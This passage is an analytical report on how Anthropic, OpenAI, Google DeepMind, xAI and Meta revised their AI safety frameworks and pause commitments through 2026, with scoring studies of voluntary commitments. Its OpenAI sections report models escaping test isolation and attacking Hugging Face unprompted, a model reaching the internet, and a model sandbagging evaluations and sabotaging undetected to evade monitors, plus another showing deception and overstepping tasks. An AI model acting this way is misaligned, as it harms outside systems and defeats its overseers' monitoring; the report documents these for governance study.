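Other critics objected that Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to see the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, in which he argued that scaling policies were a more realistic way to get a pause than demanding one immediately. Karnofsky accepted part of this criticism. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but agreed that people had easily got the impression that the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Legislators, other labs and job applicants may already have acted on that impression.

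In exchange, Anthropic offered mostly information. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but targets it will openly grade itself on. By April it had reported meeting two of them, one of which required it only to launch a set of ambitious security projects, not finish them. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are and whether the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

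A risk report requires outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and its published version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met. Any one of the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust can find that the second is met. At the launch of version 3.0, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required outside review, though it was already running trial reviews.

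These measures are real, and the risk reports are more thorough than anything in the old policy. A report can give readers useful warning that the risk is high, but unlike a pause, it does not stop training.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Not all the changes go in the same direction.

Version 3.1, of April 2, restated that Anthropic could still choose to pause. By version 3.4, Anthropic's stated policy was to "strongly consider" pausing even where no rule required it. This reassured some readers, although every company is free to pause. Version 3.2 clearly strengthened the policy by giving the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological weapons. Previously, a model reached it by significantly helping a moderately funded team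 with expert support. Now a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. But the old threshold applied only to weapons far worse than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons about as bad, so it is hard to say which is stricter overall.

Some smaller changes weakened checks inside the company. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to criticise each risk report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog accurately but vaguely describes this as a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback. Version 3.4 also cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That is plausible,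 but the company had cited this large readership as a safeguard against excessive redaction. In the same version, it promised to disclose each redaction in the public report.

The threshold for AI research changed most. In version 3.0, a model would reach it by being able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Progress compounds, so if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace makes it 81-fold (9 × 9).

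In version 3.4, of July 8, Anthropic added another comparison to the second test. The pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace that the company saw before AI contributed much. Suppose, for example, that the fastest earlier pace was 1.0, and that today's pace is 1.5 with AI tools but would be 0.7 without them because other sources of progress have slowed. That would meet the threshold in version 3.1, because 1.5 is more than twice 0.7, but not the one in version 3.4, because 1.5 is less than twice 1.0. The trend must also now be "likely to" lead to further acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

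The added comparison has a reasonable purpose. The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which may not be happening if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But the comparison can only make the threshold harder to meet, and within four months Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the revised threshold.

### The five questions, applied

| Change | Notice? | Reason? | Equal replacement? | Just before the old rule applied? | Can outsiders check? |
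|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: next level no longer defined in advance | In the changelog, not in the update log | Yes | Partly | Yes, by seven weeks | The text, yes |
| May 2025: more insiders excluded | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by eight days | Not the number of insiders |
| February 2026: unilateral pause dropped | Yes, prominently | Yes, at length | No | Probably | The text, yes |
| July 2026: research threshold narrowed | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, by months | Hardly, since the data are secret |

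Anthropic does well on notice and reasons, and badly on replacement and timing. The "probably" for February 2026 is based on what the company wrote in its update log two weeks before it rewrote the policy. Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of the two AI research thresholds then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. It also said that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Saying this in advance is better than changing the policy afterwards and pretending otherwise, but it also confirms that Anthropic wanted the change partly because the old rule was close to applying.

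Anthropic eroded its written promise when it dropped the pause and put nothing equally strong in its place. It argued that keeping the promise might make the world as a whole more dangerous, not that its models had become less dangerous. If that argument is right, the new policy could be the better one, but the people who relied on the old promise have still lost it. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, though knowing how many employees have access to the weights would largely settle the question.

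### The AI research threshold in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's own estimate put it close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements from August. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

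Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.03. A strict cutoff at 2 invites this problem because honest staff who have every reason to want a number below it can find one without misstating any fact. METR had already complained, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk.

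On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still rated the risk from automated research as low. It said that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. But in early November, Anthropic told investors in a share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). On November 5, METR published the results of about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was much of the reason.

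Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, read only the redacted report. She compared it with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said so itself by the end of the month.

Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR's main comparison also differs slightly from the one in the policy. It compared against the pace a year earlier, when AI was already helping, and looked at well-specified tasks, which AI improves on most easily.

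Assuming Anthropic's statements are accurate, the table compares what the company would have had to do under the policy in force in 2025 with what it must do under the current one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | At least ASL-4, meaning protection against theft by states | Security research and central logging; protection at roughly that level is a recommendation to the industry |
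| Misaligned models | Probably a written case that the risks were acceptable | Alignment assessments, with findings in the risk report |
| If safeguards are not ready | Equally strong interim measures, or no training of comparable or stronger models | No automatic delay |
| Outside scrutiny | Input from outside experts | Review by at least one outside party if the public report is heavily redacted |

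The 2025 column is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. Anthropic never defined ASL-4 security, and it had spelled out the procedure for missing safeguards only for ASL-3. It would have had to write the ASL-4 standard once a model needed it, which the promise dropped in March 2025 was meant to prevent. The 2025 and 2026 thresholds also differ. The 2025 version required an actual or projected gain of roughly a thousandfold in effective computing power within one year, based on an estimate that the normal gain was about 35-fold. If the normal gain is closer to the ninefold in Anthropic's later example, doubling the pace gives an 81-fold gain, which could meet the 2026 test but would fall far short of the 2025 one.

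Anthropic had said that a company acting alone would find it very hard to protect against theft by states. If both conditions had been met under the 2025 text, Anthropic would have had to find equally strong interim measures, stop training stronger models, invoke the footnote about competitors, or publicly amend the policy after crossing the threshold. Any of these would have been awkward. Under the 2026 text, it must produce written documentation and let an outside party read it, but it can continue training.

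### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several costly steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main purposes were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will extend it if necessary.

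Constantin lists the other steps. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, and this has delayed some launches. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

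Anthropic held back a model because its security was not good enough, which is close to what the old promise was for. It did so in a tight race and within days of listing its shares, when it had strong reasons to look fast. The February rewrite had weakened the commitment, but at least this once the company did more than the new text required.

Commentators disagree about how much the steps slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continues during the delay, though he thinks his model somewhat understates the effect. He expects that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all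 white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a starting point for a legal rule.

Lifland's estimate of the delay is a fair measure of how much progress slows, but it doesn't measure safety, since the stated aim was to secure the weights. Six weeks of security work could help a lot even if progress barely slows. It is unclear whether six weeks is enough, and Anthropic has not tied the restart to a standard that others could inspect.

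Some people doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but the company had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October share filing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). This was presumably the same delay, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may also be able to see what its computers are doing.

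The release pause is even harder to assess. It is an if-then commitment whose condition is that the classifiers "improve", and without a published measure of improvement, nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the company has met it. Anthropic had made a new frontier model available to all users on November 9, three weeks before the essay (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

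All of these steps are voluntary. Amodei calls them unilateral first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and none of them is in version 3.4 of the policy. Anthropic could shorten the 14 days or resume general releases without amending any document, and it would not have to record the change in the changelog that made the earlier revisions easy to trace. The first date to watch is January 2027, when the company will either start pretraining or extend the delay. If it starts, a description of how its security had changed since November would let others judge whether it had met the higher standard or only postponed it.

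## Changes in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic logs its revisions and gives reasons for them. Its main competitors have explained less, and many of their changes are small, such as replacing "will" with "may" or removing a committee's name. OpenAI loosened parts of its written framework in April 2025, but it became much stricter in practice in the second half of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. It did so mostly through measures that go beyond the framework.

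### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. On April 15, 2025, it replaced the beta with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was still in force when the company's troubles began in 2026.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that OpenAI must test for | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
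| Condition for release | Risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk is "high" or lower once safeguards are in place | A model at the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development too |
| If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

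The most criticised change was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test, before release, how well each frontier model could change people's minds. A model rated "high" would be as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a whole country, and one rated "critical" could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle the problem through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for misuse after release.

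OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The new list includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Ordinary propaganda does not meet the last criterion, because it works slowly and a society can respond to it. This is a fair reason for not treating election spam like a biological weapon, but a poor one for no longer checking whether a model has reached the old critical level for persuasion. Such a model could presumably persuade the people whose job is to respond. A developer also has to keep measuring persuasion to know which kind of model it has.

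OpenAI probably did not drop the persuasion category so that it could release new models. It released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the new framework, but it had rated its earlier models no higher than medium for persuasion, and the old rules allowed the release of a medium model.

OpenAI has since brought back a version of the category in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's AI transparency act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and the new framework covers it. According to the framework, the two documents together describe the company's practices, although they may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers need both to learn what OpenAI has promised about manipulation.

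OpenAI also dropped a less noticeable commitment, to look for new kinds of risk. The 2023 version of its framework set up a dedicated workstream for this, on the grounds that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent promise in the later text. A shorter list of known risks is harder to defend without a commitment to look for new ones.

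OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make the clause narrower than the headlines suggested. The Decoder also noted the condition about overall risk. The duty to announce an adjustment is useful because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has kept it, but OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.

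Some of the revision made the framework stronger. OpenAI added the Safeguards Reports for High models. For a Critical model, it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. In one way this is weaker than the 2023 rule, since the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard and judges that it has met that standard. But the new rule gave staff instructions for when a model reached the threshold, which happened sixteen months later.

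### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI each revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which gave the researchers two before-and-after comparisons.

In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0, and the most relevant changes concern the period after release. Version 2.0 listed the evidence the company would use to monitor a released model, including misuse incidents, continued testing of the safeguards, and statistics on how it escalated problems. Version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring". Under version 2.0, the company "will" update a model's safety case (its structured argument that the model is acceptably safe) through further attacks on the safeguards and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, it "may" do so if the monitoring suggests a need. A company could comply with version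 3.0 while doing almost no follow-up, which would have been hard to reconcile with version 2.0.

Google DeepMind also made its thresholds less precise. It removed a number from the threshold for automated AI research and merged two cybersecurity thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, into a single definition. For weapons, it replaced references to specific kinds of help, such as dual-use laboratory protocols, with "uplift in reference scenarios". The old version also named three internal councils that would review decisions. The new one refers to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer ask whether the right council met.

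Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The two companies had access to much the same research but drew opposite conclusions about whether the risk belongs in a framework. Google DeepMind's addition makes it hard to argue that nobody can write a usable threshold for this risk, though its own threshold may turn out to be poor.

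xAI's changes between February and August 2025 are easier to judge because they nearly all go one way. In February xAI committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which is a different and smaller thing. In February it would notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats. In August it wrote "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found that "may" had replaced "would" throughout.

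xAI had labelled the February document a draft, and companies are entitled to change drafts. Still, it had published the draft as its answer to the Seoul commitments, and it gave no clear reason for turning duties into options. The August text does have strengths. It scores well for protecting whistleblowers and for promising to disclose risk information. It also sets quantitative thresholds, which most companies avoid, though xAI describes these as measures it "may utilize".

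### Meta, and thresholds that depend on other companies

Meta's framework contains one of the firmest commitments in the industry, that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR still quoted this commitment in December 2025. However, the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists.

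The word "uniquely" makes Meta's commitment depend on what its competitors release. If a rival had already released a model able to guide a small group through one of the listed scenarios, a Meta model with the same ability would not uniquely enable that scenario and would fall below the threshold. The commitment would have narrowed while its text stayed the same, so comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

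Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a looser form of the same idea. When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company may now consider how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

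If several companies use the same rule, each release can raise the limit for the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose the riskiest model on the market has a risk score of 100, and four companies are each willing to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. They could release models in turn at 110, 121, about 133 and about 146, raising the highest risk on the market by nearly half without breaking the rule. OpenAI's clause is better designed, because its conditions would rule out the first of these steps. But it would still let OpenAI lower its own standard to one slightly better than the worst competitor's. Anthropic's old footnote about competitors had a similar effect.

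### What two outside assessments found

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks by percentage on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a much stronger framework is possible using only commitments that companies have already made.

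These scores are low against demanding criteria that SaferAI largely wrote itself, based on its earlier proposal for managing AI risk. The scoring also involves judgment and gives credit for the presence of a commitment, regardless of its quality. A low score isn't evidence of erosion, because the framework may have been vague from the start.

A much smaller part of the study concerns erosion. Its conclusion that commitments "have sometimes weakened over time, without clear justification" is based on revisions at two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is enough to show that this happens but not how often. The study cautions that it scored documents, not conduct. It also suggests that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored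 best.

In their treatment of risks, companies scored lowest on loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The median score was 6%, and most companies described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take. This result looks more important now than when it was published.

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They called this "moving the goalposts". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, produces the index. Its seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, mostly from public material. Five of the companies also completed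 a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI failed.

The institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and its panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, professors who share that concern. Another panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral, a French developer that also received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. But readers who don't share the panel's views can still check the finding about pauses against what the companies wrote.

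"Weakened or eliminated" covers very different cases. METR's comparison of December 2025 found that all four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) still had conditions for halting development. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. "Weakened" fits OpenAI and Google DeepMind better, because their frameworks have clauses about rivals and leave more room for judgment. The evidence against Meta is the weakest. Its promise to stop development was intact in December, so either Meta changed it in the following seven months or the reviewers were judging something other than the wording. xAI is not among the four, but METR found no condition for halting development in its framework that could have been weakened or eliminated.

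### OpenAI's incident and the first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

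OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

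In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on models used by its own staff and on the biggest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

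Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was critical, noting that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. That is true, and OpenAI didn't claim otherwise. It restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after the announcement. But OpenAI is doing more than public relations, since it is running new monitors at a fifth of the cost of what they monitor.

### The first model rated Critical

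Separately from the break-in, OpenAI had been testing an upcoming model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

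OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required this slowdown. This tested an if-then commitment in practice, because OpenAI had written down the condition in advance and acted when the model appeared to meet it, before it was sure.

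On a strict reading, the framework may have required more than OpenAI did. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it allowed work that met its new requirements to continue. This complied with the framework if the controls OpenAI listed on August 7 amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI itself judged whether they did, and it was writing the standard while the model that had to meet it was already in training.

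OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI also reported evidence that the new safeguards worked. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the July incident, gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra did not try in any.

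OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it first raised the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that the model did this under instruction and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI had added after July, and Astra, the first model released under those protections, was better at evading it.

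### A second pause and a shelved model

On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and was broader than an earlier pause, which did not cover evaluation. A month before, the company had described new network controls designed so that a single failure would not let a model reach the internet. Either more than one thing went wrong, or the controls did not yet cover that model or did not work as designed.

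OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI had not yet turned these ideas into a rule.

The same day, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

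Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked how the company had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision great news but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test that caught the problem may not fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

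It is unclear whether OpenAI's written framework required it to hold the model back. Deception and overstepping are not among the three risks the framework tracks. However, when OpenAI prepared the first Astra for release, it treated unauthorised action by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, so a successor with similar abilities would presumably have had to pass the same test. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market because of a test result, before the model had harmed any customer.

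OpenAI set out its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. They cover three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI now trains models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, and a separate system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

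### Whether the rules grew stricter before or after harm

| OpenAI's action in 2026 | What prompted it | Published rule beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| Stricter controls on Astra (August 7) | Test results | Yes, the Critical threshold |
| Monitoring of all runs with tools, for the most capable models | Mainly the break-in | No |
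| Pause of training and evaluation (September 20 to October 1) | A research model reached the internet | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (reported September 28) | Test results | Unclear |
| Training without live internet access | Mainly the two incidents | No |

Most of the new rules came after something had gone wrong. The first two actions, on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, both followed from tests that OpenAI ran before a release. OpenAI's framework had always put most of the effort into this stage, with much less preparation for a model that did damage while still in the laboratory.

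The 2025 framework anticipated that danger, but only for Critical models. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, had no part in the July incident. OpenAI had never rated the models involved Critical, yet they got out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to attack the company. This comes uncomfortably close to the second half of the Critical definition. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not the kind of hardened target it had in mind, or that the agents had reduced safeguards. It has said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That may be right, but the problem is that the testing took place without them.

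A defender of OpenAI could fairly say that nobody writes perfect rules for a new technology in advance, and that responsible companies learn from incidents. Aviation became safe largely in this way. Stelling and colleagues give the standard objection that some AI harms could be too large or too permanent to learn from. OpenAI was lucky that the July break-in did not cause harm of that kind.

In late 2026, OpenAI was using safeguards that its 2025 framework did not require, so the text understated the company's practice. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to include the new safeguards, and in September that it was working on a way to codify its safety documentation. Until a safeguard is in a published commitment, OpenAI can remove it without breaking a promise. The monitoring deserves the closest attention, because it uses computing power every day and will seem least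 necessary after a long period without incidents.

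## How far companies kept promises they did not change

A developer can break a promise without changing it. Companies have reliably published what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but they have been much less reliable about publishing safety test results. Some released leading models weeks before publishing any safety report, and OpenAI said it would not publish one for one of its models.

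### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed evidence concerns the eight commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies made them first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

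Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what all sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

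One indicator measures whether companies kept their promise to publish what adversarial testing revealed about a new model's fitness for release. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong. Amazon's technical report on Nova, its flagship model at the time, described manual and automated red-teaming by staff and outsiders but left out the results. Amazon therefore scored zero on this indicator, while Anthropic got the point for publishing results on Claude 3.5. Amazon satisfied the other six indicators on public reporting, which gave it 86% on that commitment. The missing point lowered its overall score by 3.3 percentage points.

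The mean score across the sixteen companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
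| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Two had agreements giving the US government access to their models |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every area of risk that the promise lists |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
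| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two figures for model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the body of the paper. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks for security in one table but zero in the text. Counting Palantir as zero produces both the 17% and the count of eleven companies with the lowest score.

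A score of zero can mean that a company took no action or that it did not disclose what it did. Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that requires disclosure, so a company that protected its model weights well but secretly would have kept its promise and still scored zero. Some companies were probably in that position. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later scored thirteen companies, including some of the same ones. Eight disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time because of the index. Some signatories of the White House commitments also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

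Other scores are too generous. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it automatically received all four points for watermarking. Excluding that commitment, it scored 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The promises were so loosely worded that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 decisions.

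Companies' own accounts don't settle such disagreements. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

Public reporting is the fairest test of the eight, because a company that doesn't report has broken its promise. Every company described its models' capabilities. Only five published safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial testing, both of which could embarrass a company or delay a sale.

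The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed that September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the July group's businesses better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, because it signed in July along with OpenAI and Google but scored only 37%, no better than the weakest September company. The other six July signatories are all large or well funded and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Signing early probably mattered less than having the staff to write policies and reports.

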